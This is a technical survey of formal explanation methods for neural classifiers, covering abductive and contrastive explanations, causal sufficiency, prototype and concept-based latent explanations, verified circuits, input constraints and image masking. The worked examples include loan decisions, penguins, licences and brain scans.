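B-ReX ranked first, but it had an advantage because it is the researchers' own program and is designed to approximate responsibility. Shapley values divide credit by a different rule, so their distance from responsibility is not in itself an error. The results for the gradient methods are more informative, since DeepLift and Integrated Gradients came fairly close to responsibility without being designed to approximate it. Each average covers only ten formulas, none with more than ten variables.

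In *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026) want a graded measure for larger models. They object that actual causality is normally all-or-nothing and requires searching through exponentially many sets of variables to hold fixed. They replace the search with an average over randomly chosen sets. In a two-layer classifier this search is unnecessary, because holding other features fixed has no effect, but finding the smallest contrastive explanations can still be hard.

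### When one feature affects another

The equivalences depend on the assumption that features do not affect each other. Beckers (2022) drops this assumption in *Causal Explanations and XAI*, using the example of a bank that grants a loan if income plus five times savings exceeds 225,000, where savings are the initial deposit plus three tenths of income.

Beckers distinguishes three kinds of sufficiency. Facts are directly sufficient if they guarantee the outcome whatever happens to every other variable. Abductive explanations require this kind of sufficiency. For example, savings of 45,001 are directly sufficient for the loan. Facts are weakly sufficient if they guarantee the outcome as long as nobody interferes with anything else. An income of 50,000 and a deposit of 25,000 are weakly sufficient, because they lead to savings of 40,000 and a total of 250,000. But an applicant who hears that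 her income and deposit are enough might spend 20,000 of her savings, and the bank would then refuse her.

The third kind, strong sufficiency, specifies variables that nobody may interfere with. Here the explanation would be that her income and deposit are enough provided that she does not interfere with her savings. Her savings can still change, as long as they follow from her income and deposit as before, whereas a support set would hold them at a fixed value.

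The same distinction affects advice to a refused applicant with an income of 75,000 and savings of 25,000. If her savings stay fixed, she needs an income of just over 100,000. If they grow with her income, just over 85,000 is enough. A contrastive explanation computed from the classifier alone gives the first figure, which overstates what she has to do.

Beckers also defines an actual cause differently. It is part of a minimal sufficient explanation, and some other value in its place would have made that explanation worse. Consider an applicant with an income of 250,000 and a deposit of 50,000. Her income alone guarantees the loan, but her deposit would have secured it even with no income. On Halpern's definition, her income is only part of a cause. Beckers calls an income of 250,000 rather than 200,000 a cause, because 200,000 would not have been enough by itself. She can use this if she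 plans to change jobs and spend her savings.

Beckers proves that if no feature affects another, the three kinds of sufficiency coincide and a cause in this sense is a member of some minimal sufficient set. For a classifier, such a set is an abductive explanation. By the duality, the features in abductive explanations are the same as those in contrastive explanations, so they are also the parts of causes under Halpern's definition. The two definitions then differ only in whether a1 is a cause or part of one.

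Beckers regards the assumption that inputs are independent as an extreme limitation. I agree when the goal is advice about what to do, but the assumption is accurate for explaining the program's own decision. The classifier takes the numbers on the application form as given, and changing the income on the form does not change the savings on it.

Even then, the two-layer model omits the network's hidden units, which depend on the inputs. In the forest fire example, where either lightning or a match is enough, Halpern adds variables that record whether the fire came from the lightning alone, the match alone or both. If we hold the "lightning alone" and "match alone" variables at their actual value of 0, removing the lightning prevents the fire, so the lightning becomes a full cause by itself. Every combination of lightning and match still gives the same result, and only the description of what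 happens in between has changed.

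## The internal view: reasons stated in hidden features, concepts and components

The two-layer causal model treats everything between a network's input and its decision as a single equation. On the internal view, the reason for a decision lies inside that equation, for example in a hidden feature that responds to beaks or in a small group of units that largely determines the decision.

The case for this view is that a single pixel means very little. A reader who learns which 500 pixels guaranteed the label of a handwritten digit still doesn't know what pattern in them mattered. Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, argue that pixels are the wrong level of abstraction for people reading explanations. If a network has hidden features that represent birds' beaks and crests, a reason stated in those terms could be short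 and meaningful.

### Hidden values as features

To carry the definitions over, we split the network into an encoder f, which turns the input into a list of hidden values, and a head g, which turns those values into a class. Let z = f(v) be the hidden values for the instance. A set X of hidden features is a weak abductive explanation if

∀h ∈ H: (hᵢ = zᵢ for every i in X) → g(h) = c

where H is the set of hidden values that the guarantee has to cover. Minimality and contrastive explanations work as before, and the hitting-set duality holds for any choice of H.

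In the two-pair example, the encoder computes h1 and h2, and the head checks whether they add up to at least 1.5. Both are 1 when all inputs are on. Fixing only one of them lets the total fall to 1, so the only abductive explanation is {h1, h2}, and the contrastive explanations are {h1} and {h2}. One reason, "each pair has an input on", replaces the four input-level abductive explanations. It doesn't specify whether a1 or b1 was responsible for h1, which a later section covers.

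We know what h1 means because we wrote the formula for it. The hidden values in a trained network come without labels, and the methods below differ mainly in how they assign meaning to those values.

### Prototype networks

Some networks have meaningful hidden features by design. ProtoPNet, an image classifier from 2019, stores prototypes, which are encoded patches from training images. It compares each patch of a new image with every prototype. A prototype's activation is its highest similarity to any patch, and the head computes a weighted sum of the activations for each class.

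Soria and colleagues illustrate this with two kinds of penguin.

| Prototype | Activation | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Emperor neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Black back, white belly | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Royal beak | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Royal crest | 2 | 0 | 15 |

The scores are 47 for emperor and 115 for royal, so the class is royal penguin. ProtoPNet explains a decision by showing the prototypes with the highest activations, up to a preset number. If that number is one, the explanation is that the royal beak prototype has an activation of 8 and every other activation is 8 or below. But an image with activations of 6, 7, 1, 8 and 2 also fits this explanation, and it scores 137 for emperor and 115 for royal, so its class is emperor penguin.

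An abductive latent explanation rules out such cases. The simplest algorithm adds prototypes in order of activation, highest first, until the class is certain. Here the second prototype is the emperor neck patch, with an activation of 3, so every unlisted activation is at most 3. In the worst case, the emperor beak and the belly are both at 3 and the crest is at 0. The scores are then 81 for emperor and 95 for royal, so two prototypes are enough. The neck patch is evidence for the wrong species, but it belongs in the explanation because its activation is an upper bound on the unlisted ones.

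Soria and colleagues trained a ProtoPNet on each of seven datasets, starting with ten prototypes per class, and counted how many the explanations needed.

| Dataset | Correctly classified images | Misclassified images |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 8.8 | none sampled |
| Stanford Cars | 12.3 | 140.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 36.9 | 61.9 |
| Oxford Pets | 67.9 | 122.8 |
| Oxford Flowers | 193.6 | 525.5 |
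| CUB-200 (birds) | 217.0 | 352.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 867.6 | 940.8 |

They conclude that nearly all of ProtoPNet's usual ten-prototype explanations are misleading. An average above ten doesn't show that, especially for the cars, but ten prototypes are clearly far too few on most of the datasets.

Their other algorithms use geometry. If a patch is at distance 2 from one prototype, and that prototype is at distance 5 from another, the patch must be between 3 and 7 from the second. Each similarity in the explanation therefore limits others outside it, and the algorithms need no solver. The explanations are sets of patch-prototype pairs, which averaged 671 pairs for correctly classified birds and contained all 98,000 for misclassified ones. Soria and colleagues treat this length as a finding about prototype networks rather than a limitation of their method, but some of it may come from the method,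 because the algorithms test bounds instead of actual images and may miss a shorter set that also guarantees the class.

The design of the head strongly affects the length of the explanations. *Beyond L₂* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to other prototype networks, including PIP-Net, in which each class depends on few prototypes and no weight is negative. PIP-Net's shortest explanations averaged 18 prototypes for birds, 30 for pets and 103 for flowers. The new ProtoPNet models needed 314, 99 and 199, respectively.

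### Concepts from captions

Most networks have no prototypes. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) get their concepts from CLIP, a model with separate encoders for images and text that places an image close to its caption in a shared space. To find the direction for "wheel", they insert the word into dozens of templates, such as "a photo of a wheel", encode these captions and average the results. They also fit a linear map from the vision model's hidden values to CLIP's space, and another back.

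They then treat each concept as a feature with two settings, present as it was or erased. Let E(z, R) be the hidden values after erasing the concepts in a set R. A set of concepts X is a weak abductive explanation if

g(E(z, R)) = c for every R that contains no member of X

and a set Y is a weak contrastive explanation if

g(E(z, R)) ≠ c for some R that contains only members of Y

This guarantee is narrower than the one for prototypes. It covers only edited versions of a single image's hidden values, so even if "taxi" explains the class of one car photograph, another photograph with the same strength of "taxi" may still get a different class.

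With 300 concepts, there are too many sets R to test, so Canizales and colleagues assume that restoring an erased concept never moves the prediction away from the original class. The worst case for X is then to erase everything outside it, which takes one run of the head to check. In a test on frequent explanations, they restored ten random concepts one at a time and checked the class after each. The class stayed the same in 52.5% to 99.1% of checks, depending on the group of images, and in half of the groups the rate was below 74%. They read this as support for the assumption "in a probabilistic sense", but at the lower rates "guarantee" is too strong a word.

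Testing a contrastive explanation does not depend on the assumption. If erasing only some members of Y changes the class, those members form a smaller contrastive set, so Y is not minimal. A minimal Y must therefore change the class when all of it is erased. Canizales and colleagues infer that violating the assumption does not harm contrastive explanations. But two of their algorithms shrink sets by removing one concept at a time, and when the assumption fails, this process can stop before the set is minimal, as it can with probabilistic explanations.

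The first of their three algorithms tries every set of up to two concepts. The second is the hitting-set search from the section on listing explanations, limited to 250 rounds. The third collects the explanations found for a whole group of images, such as all correctly labelled cars, and tests each one on every other image in the group.

### Three ways to erase a concept

Concept directions overlap, which makes it hard to erase one without affecting another. Suppose the hidden values are (1, 1), "wheel" has the direction (1, 0) and "taxi" has the direction (0.6, 0.8). We measure a concept's strength by the dot product of the hidden values with its direction, which is 1 for "wheel" and 1.4 for "taxi". Subtracting the wheel component gives (0, 1) and lowers "taxi" to 0.8. To erase "wheel" and keep "taxi" at 1.4, we have to move to (0, 1.75) instead.

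Ortho, the method Canizales and colleagues propose, makes the second kind of correction. It finds the smallest change that brings the dot products with the erased concepts to zero and leaves the other dot products as they were. SpLiCE, an earlier method, rewrites the hidden values as a sum of a few concept directions and drops the unwanted ones. LEACE uses labelled examples to find a small change after which no linear classifier can detect the concept.

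The experiments used three classifiers, CLIP itself and two older image networks, ResNet18 and VGG19, with vocabularies of 150 to 300 concepts. The images came from RIVAL10, which has ten classes of animals and objects, and EuroSAT, a set of satellite photographs. The next table lists the most common explanations for car images that ResNet18 classified correctly, with the share of those images each applies to. A minus sign means the hidden values point away from the concept.

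| Erasure | Abductive | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|
| Ortho | −flight (88%); taxi (86%) | drive, −flight, −animal, −wild, −hunter, −farm (19%) |
| SpLiCE | wagon, continental, golf, civic (17%) | civic (47%) |
| LEACE | none found | wheel, −barrier (89%); civic (88%) |

"Civic" and "golf" presumably appear because they are also car names. Every row uses the same network and photographs, so the differences come from the erasure method. The Ortho row also contains a contradiction. If "taxi" alone guarantees the class, every contrastive explanation of that image must include "taxi". The six-concept set doesn't include it, yet the two shares add up to 105%, so both explanations were reported for some images. For those images, "taxi" passed the quick test but does not meet the definition.

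Most explanations had eight concepts or fewer, and in most groups ten explanations or fewer were enough to cover every image. A single image, however, could have hundreds or thousands of explanations. Ortho with the hitting-set search took only five to ten minutes for 700 images. LEACE has to compute a new transformation for each set of concepts, and it usually ran out of time before finding any abductive explanations. SpLiCE failed on VGG19, because rewriting the hidden values often changed the class before anything had been erased.

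Canizales and colleagues checked their maps with separately trained detectors for wings and horns. On ResNet18, erasing "horns" reduced the reading for horns from 0.65 to only 0.42, and also reduced the reading for wings from 0.18 to 0.14. On VGG19, mapping to CLIP's space and back without erasing anything raised the reading for wings from 0.003 to 0.33 and lowered the reading for horns from 0.99 to 0.44. An explanation of VGG19 may therefore describe the maps as much as the network.

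### Who chooses the vocabulary

An explanation can only mention concepts in the chosen vocabulary. Canizales and colleagues started with about 13,000 words from image captions, removed near-duplicates and words too close to the class names, and kept those with the strongest average activation. They then tested whether erasing the whole vocabulary changes the predicted class. If it doesn't, the head is using information the vocabulary doesn't capture. With CLIP and 50 concepts, two of the three erasure methods changed the class on fewer than half of the images. With 150 concepts, all three changed it on at least three quarters.

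The experiments left out every image whose class survived this test, so the results on coverage apply only to decisions that the vocabulary could explain. Some explanations are also strange. One of the most common for CLIP's correctly labelled ships consists of "boat", "sausage", "wreck" and "sea". We can't tell from erasure alone whether "sausage" reveals a spurious cue in the model or is the nearest available word for a shape that has no name on the list.

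### Provable circuits

Research on circuits needs no vocabulary because it names parts of the network itself. A circuit is a subset of components, such as units or convolutional filters, that reproduces the network's behaviour when fixed values replace the outputs of all the others, a step called patching. Researchers usually check a circuit on a sample of inputs, so it may fail on inputs very close to the ones they tried.

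Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a verifier instead. Let f(x) now stand for the whole network's output scores and f_C(x | α) for the scores when only the circuit C runs normally and the other components have the values α. A circuit is input-robust over a region Z if, for a fixed α and a tolerance t,

‖f_C(x | α) − f(x)‖ ≤ t for every x in Z

The circuit is patching-robust if the same bound holds at each of a few reference inputs for every α that some input in Z can produce. Either property is proved by joining a copy of the circuit to the full network and using the verifier to check whether the two outputs can differ by more than t.

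A circuit therefore explains behaviour over a region rather than a single decision. It must match the network's scores to within t, but the class can still change if t is large compared with the gap between the top two classes. The result also depends on the patching values α. In the two-pair network, both ReLU units output 0 for every input within 0.5 of the instance, so if we patch with zeros, the empty circuit reproduces the network exactly in that region. This empty circuit corresponds to the empty explanation in the local view.

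Hadad and colleagues distinguish four grades of minimality, using a toy network with two binary inputs. Its six components compute x2, x1, x1, x1 ⊕ x2, x1 ⊕ x2 and 0, where ⊕ is exclusive or. The output combines all six with ⊕. The repeated terms cancel, so the output equals x2.

| Grade | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | removing some one component breaks the circuit | components 1 to 5 |
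| Locally minimal | removing any one component breaks it | components 1, 2 and 3 |
| Subset-minimal | removing any group of components breaks it | components 2 and 4 |
| Smallest | no working circuit has fewer components | component 1 |

The circuit of components 1, 2 and 3 is only locally minimal because we can remove 2 and 3 together, which leaves component 1 computing x2. Adding a component can also break a circuit, since component 1 works alone but computes x2 ⊕ x1 when combined with component 2.

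Deletion is certain to reach a subset-minimal circuit only if adding components never breaks a working circuit. Hadad and colleagues prove that it never does when the circuit must be robust to both inputs and patching, the patching region includes the input region, and any hidden values that occur separately can also occur together. A blocking set is a group of components whose removal breaks the circuit whatever else we keep. Under the same conditions, a version of the duality holds, in which a smallest hitting set of all the blocking sets is a smallest circuit. Searching for blocking sets of up to three components gives a lower bound on the size of any circuit. In some runs, the circuit found by deletion was exactly this size, so it was a smallest circuit.

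The main experiments compared circuits found by ordinary checks with circuits found by verification. The ordinary checks used sampled inputs in the first four rows and patching with zeros in the last four. Components were units for the digit data and were filters for the other data. TaxiNet is the set of wing-camera images from taxiing aircraft.

| Property | Data | Size, ordinary | Robust | Size, verified | Time, verified |
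|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| Inputs | MNIST | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 s |
| Inputs | GTSRB | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 s |
| Inputs | TaxiNet | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 s |
| Patching | CIFAR-10 | 65.1 | 46.4% | 65.6 | 5,409 s |
| Patching | MNIST | 20.0 | 58.0% | 17.0 | 715 s |
| Patching | GTSRB | 32.6 | 38.0% | 34.3 | 2,907 s |
| Patching | TaxiNet | 5.8 | 57.1% | 5.4 | 176 s |

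The verified circuits are all robust by construction, and the table shows that this robustness required few extra components, at most about three on average. The ordinary method often picked a circuit of nearly the same size that failed somewhere in the region. It took less than a second, while verification took between three minutes and an hour and a half.

### Circuits that survive a change of examples

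A circuit also depends on the examples that researchers use to find it. To limit this dependence, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, delete each example with a probability of, say, 0.6, run any circuit-finding method on the rest, and repeat this 1,000 times. A component joins the circuit only if the method selects it with a probability above a threshold such as 0.95. These settings guarantee, with 99.9% confidence, that adding, removing or replacing any one example would not change the decision to include it.

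The method works on much larger models than a verifier can handle, including ResNet-101 and the language model GPT-2 Small. On three language tasks, the certified circuits matched the accuracy of ordinary circuits with 38% to 75% fewer connections. On ImageNet photographs, certified circuits with about a third of the network's components labelled 95% of images correctly, compared with 83% for ordinary circuits with 70% of the components and 78% for the full network.

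The certified circuits were probably more accurate than the full network because Anani and colleagues tested each circuit only on images of its own class. A "crocodile" circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would score 100% on this test. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen to be difficult, the full network was right 7% of the time and the certified circuits 94%, so the circuits must have disagreed with the network on at least 87% of the images. The circuits may contain components useful for recognizing a class, but they can't be the reason for decisions the network did not make. The certificate covers only which components belong to the circuit, not whether the circuit computes what the network does.

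### Hidden values that no input produces

Erasure and patching both set hidden values directly, which may produce a combination that no input produces. Suppose an encoder turns an input x between 0 and 1 into the hidden values x and 1 − x, and the head outputs 1 if their sum is at least 0.5. The sum is always 1, so the head outputs 1 for every input. At x = 1, the hidden values are 1 and 0. If we treat them as independent and set the first to 0, the head outputs 0. The first value then seems necessary for the decision, although no input could change the output.

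An abductive explanation that covers impossible combinations of hidden values as well as possible ones is still correct, though it may be too long. A contrastive explanation, however, can be false, because its only witness may be a combination that no image produces. Concept erasure tests only a limited set of edits, which may include impossible combinations and miss possible ones, so even its abductive explanations are not guaranteed to hold for real images.

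Hadad and colleagues test a circuit for input-robustness by patching with zeros, which may be a combination that no input produces. For patching-robustness, they use only values that some input produces, but they run the circuit on a different input, so the mixture may still be impossible. Their proof that deletion reaches a subset-minimal circuit assumes that all such mixtures can occur, which is false in the example with x and 1 − x.

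*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes "hidden pathways", parts of a network that are inactive on natural inputs but become active and affect the output when someone edits the hidden values. An edit can therefore change the class through a pathway that the network never uses on natural inputs. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), one team showed that patching can succeed through a dormant parallel pathway, and another disputed how common such cases are in practice.

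A verifier could remove the false witnesses by checking whether some input produces a given set of hidden values. But it would have to analyze the encoder again, which usually contains most of the network.

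## Which alternative inputs should an explanation consider?

Input features can form impossible combinations, just as hidden values can. On the logical view, a counterexample that describes a pregnant man refutes an explanation, but a doctor would ignore it. The logical, local, probabilistic and causal views all test a reason by varying the features outside it. They differ in which alternatives they consider: every input, inputs within a distance ε, random inputs from some distribution, copies of an image with parts covered, or a set of contexts that somebody has chosen.

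Let A be the set of alternatives, which always includes the instance itself. Removing inputs from A makes the class easier to guarantee and an input that changes it harder to find. Every abductive explanation over the original set therefore contains one over the reduced set, and every contrastive explanation over the reduced set contains one over the original set. Narrowing the alternatives thus tends to shorten abductive explanations, which answer "Why?", and lengthen contrastive explanations, which answer "Why not?".

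### One decision, several reasons

Suppose a delivery firm's program applies the two-pair formula to four yes-or-no answers. It shortlists anyone who has a lorry licence or a forklift certificate and also has a car licence or a motorcycle licence. Nobody can get a lorry licence without a car licence, so only 12 of the 16 possible combinations of answers can be true. An applicant answers yes to all four questions, and the program shortlists her.

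| Alternatives | Reasons for the decision |
|---|---|
| All 16 forms | lorry and car; lorry and motorcycle; forklift and car; forklift and motorcycle |
| The 12 forms that can be true | lorry; forklift and car; forklift and motorcycle |
| The same 12, equally likely, with δ = 0.8 | lorry; forklift |
| Forms that differ in at most one answer | the empty set |
| The form with every other answer "no" | the same four pairs as in the first row |

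In the second row, the lorry licence is enough by itself because a car licence always comes with it. The contrastive explanations change too. Changing the answers about car and motorcycle licences can overturn the decision when all 16 forms are considered, but the answer about the lorry licence has to change as well when only the 12 true ones are.

But the program does read the answer about the car licence. If an applicant ticks "lorry" and forgets to tick "car" or "motorcycle", the program will reject her, even though she should be accepted according to the explanation in the second row. Whether that matters depends on how often people make mistakes on the form.

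### Reasons under constraints

Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, treat a classifier as undefined for impossible inputs, so a reason only has to guarantee the class for possible inputs. Finding such a reason amounts to finding a prime implicant of "if the input is possible, the class is c", so existing algorithms still work.

In one example, a company decides which computer science students to interview based on whether they took logic, knowledge representation, probability and artificial intelligence. A student who took only probability and artificial intelligence gets an interview. If the explanation considers all inputs, the only reason is that she took both courses and did not take logic. But the university requires students to take probability before artificial intelligence. If the explanation considers only inputs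 that satisfy this constraint and two others, the reason shrinks to her having taken artificial intelligence and not logic.

Constraints can shorten a reason in this way but never require a longer one. Treating impossible inputs as refusals would instead lengthen reasons, because a reason would then also have to guarantee that the input was possible.

A shorter reason may apply to fewer people. Gorji and Rubin trained a decision tree to predict how patients recover from head injuries. For one patient with a favourable prediction, the reason over all inputs had four conditions: two clinical findings and the exclusion of two age groups. Each patient belongs to exactly one of seven age groups, so "belongs to the first group" can replace the two exclusions. The new reason has only three conditions, but it covers one age group instead of five. Gorji and Rubin return both reasons because they see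 no neutral way to choose between a shorter reason and a more general one.

Constraints can also rule out so many inputs that a reason becomes hard to recognize as one. Gorji and Rubin explained a classifier's verdict that X had won a game of noughts and crosses with three Xs in the top row. When they considered only boards that legal play could produce, one of the 46 reasons was that three particular squares were blank and a fourth held an O, with no mention of where any X was.

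*Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) shows how many such indirect reasons there can be. Its example is a classifier that outputs the value of its last feature. With eleven features, a constraint makes the last one on exactly when at least five of the other ten are on. If all eleven are on, any five of the first ten guarantee the decision. There are therefore 252 explanations made up only of features the classifier doesn't use, plus one containing the feature it does use.

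They remove the 252 by comparing coverage, the set of possible inputs that an explanation applies to. They discard an explanation if another covers all the same inputs and more. The last feature covers every input on which at least five others are on, while each group of five covers only some of these. But coverage does not always identify which features the classifier uses. In the delivery firm's case, "lorry" and "lorry and car" cover the same forms, and minimality then selects "lorry", which leaves out the check on the car licence.

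Comparing coverage also takes a lot of computation. To show that a set guarantees the class, a solver has to rule out counterexamples. To show that no other set has greater coverage, it has to consider every other set and check whether each has a counterexample. Cooper and Amgoud prove that adding this comparison raises the problem from co-NP-complete to Π₂ᴾ-complete, one level up in the polynomial hierarchy.

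Cooper and Amgoud also consider a faster alternative, which checks explanations only against the rows of a dataset. The time for one check is proportional to the number of rows times the number of features, whatever the classifier. But the explanations may contradict each other. From a sample without a platypus, we might explain that a mouse is a mammal because it gives milk and that an eagle is not a mammal because it lays eggs. A platypus does both, so the two explanations imply that it is a mammal and that it is not. Cooper and Amgoud call the absence of such conflicts coherence, and all five of their dataset-based types of explanation lack it. Only their most selective coverage-based type, computed over all possible inputs, has all seven of the properties they consider desirable.

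### Constraints learned from data

Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, extract the constraints from the training data. They remove the class column, treat each value of each feature in turn as the target, and use a solver to list short if–then rules that have no exceptions in the data. In a simplified table of census records, one rule is that anyone listed as a husband is married. They then add the rules to the solver's constraints.

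The table shows the average size of the smallest explanations for binarized neural networks, with and without the rules.

| Dataset | Abductive, all inputs | Abductive, with rules | Contrastive, all inputs | Contrastive, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 7.51 | 3.00 | 1.40 | 2.15 |
| Compas (reoffending) | 4.40 | 2.79 | 1.19 | 1.30 |
| Lending | 4.36 | 2.49 | 1.35 | 1.90 |

The longer contrastive explanations are more realistic. In one example, a classifier predicts a low income for a separated man whose record lists him as "not in family". If all inputs are considered, changing his marital status to "married" is enough to change the prediction. But a rule excludes married men who are "not in family", so the explanation has to change the "not in family" entry too.

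Heuristic methods also score much better under the rules. For the binarized networks, the share of correct explanations rose from 8% to 48% for LIME, from 59% to 95% for SHAP and from 7% to 70% for Anchor. Many of the counterexamples to their explanations must therefore have broken a rule.

However, an input can break a rule and still be possible. Yu and colleagues tested the rules on held-out records and found them about 99% accurate on average, and a typical dataset had nearly 2,000 rules. If both averages held for one dataset, a new record would break about 18 rules on average. A few unusual records may account for most of these violations, but the rules probably exclude some real people, and an explanation can fail for those people. As a partial remedy, Yu and colleagues offer an algorithm that lists the rules an explanation depends on, so that a reader can reject any doubtful rules.

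### Covering parts of an image

Nobody can write down which combinations of pixels make a possible photograph, so a common solution is to consider only copies of the original image with some pixels masked. Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2024) do this in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* with their program ReX, which needs only the classifier's outputs.

ReX divides the image into four parts, masks every combination of them with a fixed value, usually 0, and tests which masked images keep the original class. It gives each part a score that approximates its causal responsibility, then divides the parts further and repeats the tests. After several runs with different random divisions, it ranks the pixels by score and adds them to a blank image in that order until the original class returns. The resulting set of pixels is enough to produce the class against that background, but it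 may not be minimal.

Chockler and colleagues argue that masking is a suitable way to alter images, because covering one pixel doesn't change the others and a photograph with an object in front of its subject is still a valid photograph. This is a good defence of covering part of a scene, but it is less convincing for the final test, in which 95% to 97% of the image is blank on average.

The explanation can also depend on the masking value. In the two-pair network with all inputs on, masking with 0 gives the usual four pairs. If we mask with 0.3, holding one input at 1 gives a total of 1 + 0.6 = 1.6, which is above the threshold of 1.5, so any single input is enough. If we mask with 0.4, the fully masked input already has a total of 1.6, so the explanation is the empty set.

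A patch that is enough for a network to predict a class on one background does not guarantee that class for other partly masked copies of the same photograph. In Kelly and Chockler's ladybug example, ResNet50 labelled a small patch of the photograph "ladybug" on a blank background but switched to "newt" when they uncovered a few more pixels (10 according to their caption, 20 according to their text).

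Masking works quickly on large networks. Kelly and Chockler tested ResNet50, MobileNet and Swin_t on about 4,000 ImageNet images and on the PascalVOC and ECSSD photo collections. Computing all their types of explanation took about 6 seconds per image on ResNet50 and MobileNet and 16 on Swin_t. They also applied their procedure to pixel rankings from LIME and from Grad-CAM, a program that uses gradients inside the network. The sets of pixels sufficient for the class averaged 2,173 pixels with ReX's ranking (about 4% of the image) and 7,037 with LIME's (about 14%). With Grad-CAM's ranking, they averaged 2,561 pixels on ResNet50 but 30,465 on Swin_t, more than half the image.

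Kelly and Chockler wrote ReX themselves, but the comparison is reasonable because they put all three rankings through the same test. Smaller sets may not be better, though. For a photograph of a washbasin, the pixels that were enough for the label produced it with a confidence of only 0.04, compared with 0.6 for the whole image. Kelly and Chockler also looked for sets of pixels that were enough for the class, changed the class when masked, and reproduced the original confidence. These took up 53% of the image with ReX, 54% with LIME and 59% with Grad-CAM.

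### Explaining that something is absent

Masking is of little help when a classifier finds nothing. If it labels a brain scan "no tumour", there is no tumour for masking to locate. Kelly, Chockler and Blake (2025), in *Explaining Negative Classifications of AI Models in Tumor Diagnosis*, point out that a doctor might describe features of tumours that the scan lacks, but existing explanation programs cannot.

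Chockler and Halpern show that the probabilities can also lead to bad explanations. Suppose a scan is labelled "no tumour", and one of its pixels has a different value in the explanation of another scan labelled "tumour". By Halpern's measures of goodness, that pixel alone is an excellent explanation of "no tumour", though nobody would accept one pixel as the reason for ruling out a tumour. β is high because almost every scan gets that label. α is high because changing the pixel, along with some others, to the values in the second scan would typically change the label.

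Their remedy is to keep the definition but draw the alternatives from patients whom doctors already suspect of having a tumour, and to require α and β to be very close to 1. Suppose that 30% of such scans show a tumour, always at one of three sites and equally often at each. With nothing fixed, the probability of "no tumour" is 0.7, and fixing the healthy appearance of a site raises it by about 0.1. An explanation therefore has to include all three sites to reach 0.95. In the general population, where perhaps 1% of scans would show a tumour, the probability would already be 0.99 with nothing fixed.

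Another option is to include only contexts in which everything outside the most suspicious regions is a neutral colour. The explanation is then about those regions, as a radiologist's would be when defending the same conclusion to a colleague. Chockler and Halpern also suggest using the minimum size of a tumour. If the gaps between healthy-looking pixels are all smaller than that, no tumour can fit in them.

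The contrastive approach is to show an altered scan that the classifier would label "tumour". Researchers usually produce such images with a second neural network trained to generate realistic scans, so the alternatives are limited to what that network can generate. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that does not need a second network. The method first uses ReX to explain the scans that the classifier labels positive. For a scan labelled negative, it finds the most similar positive scan and takes the pixel values from that scan's explanation. It then shifts the pixels in a small rectangle of the negative scan towards these values, step by step, until the label changes, and tries a larger rectangle if the label stays the same.

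The experiments used 560 brain images and 277 photographs of skin lesions, all labelled negative, some of them wrongly. The best version of the method changed the label of 85% of the brain images within a fairly strict limit on visible change, and it did better than two generative methods at such limits. It changed the label of 67% of the skin lesion photographs at a looser limit. On these photographs, the generative methods did better only when they could alter the image substantially, and some of their results showed a completely different lesion.

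The altered images need not look like disease. Kelly and colleagues regard this as an advantage for auditing, because a change that no doctor would recognize as a tumour exposes a fault in the classifier if it produces the label "tumour". But such an image could seriously mislead someone who took it as showing what a tumour looks like.

### Choosing the range for a given use

A wide range of alternatives can reveal a dependence that nobody expected. *Causality in Explainable AI*, a web page from the British healthcare research hub CHAI, describes a brain scan that a model correctly labelled as showing a tumour. ReX found that the model was relying on the patient's eyeball. If the analyst had assumed that only the brain mattered and varied nothing else, no minimal explanation could have included the eyeball.

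Defenders of a narrow range reply that most of the surprises are irrelevant. Chockler and Halpern give the example of explaining why a picture of the seaside contains no cats. They would leave the sea out of the search because cats do not live there. This makes the explanation shorter, but it relies on a fact about cats, and the classifier might well mistake a wave for a cat. It seems safer to exclude only inputs that will never reach the classifier, and to keep those on which we merely expect it to behave sensibly.

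We can check this for a program that reads forms by counting how many of the forms it receives break the proposed constraints. If staff correct every inconsistent form beforehand, the delivery firm can safely give "lorry licence" as a reason. If they don't, or if applicants might enter false combinations on purpose, the explanation should cover all 16 forms. Advice to a rejected applicant should also leave out changes that she cannot make.

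For photographs, a useful test is to place the explanation on many other backgrounds, including partly masked copies of the original, and count how often the classifier still predicts the same class. The ladybug patch would fail on at least one of these backgrounds. For medical scans, the most important evidence is whether doctors who see the altered images catch more of the classifier's mistakes. Kelly and colleagues leave that study to future work.

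## Does redundant evidence make any single reason arbitrary?

Even if everyone agreed on which alternative inputs to consider, one decision could have a million correct abductive explanations. If a program returns only one, which one it returns usually depends on the order in which it happens to test the features.

Adding pairs to the two-pair example shows how there can be so many explanations. Suppose a network has k pairs of inputs and outputs 1 when at least one input of every pair is on, and all the inputs are on. The decision can change only if both inputs of some pair are free, so there are k contrastive explanations, one for each pair. An abductive explanation takes one input from each pair, so there are 2^k of them. With 20 pairs, there are 20 contrastive explanations and 1,048,576 abductive ones. Two abductive explanations can have no feature in common, such as {a1, …, a20} and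 {b1, …, b20}.

Swapping "and" and "or" reverses the imbalance. If the network outputs 1 when both inputs of at least one pair are on, any whole pair guarantees the decision, so there are 20 abductive explanations. Overturning the decision requires switching off one input in every pair, so there are 1,048,576 contrastive explanations.

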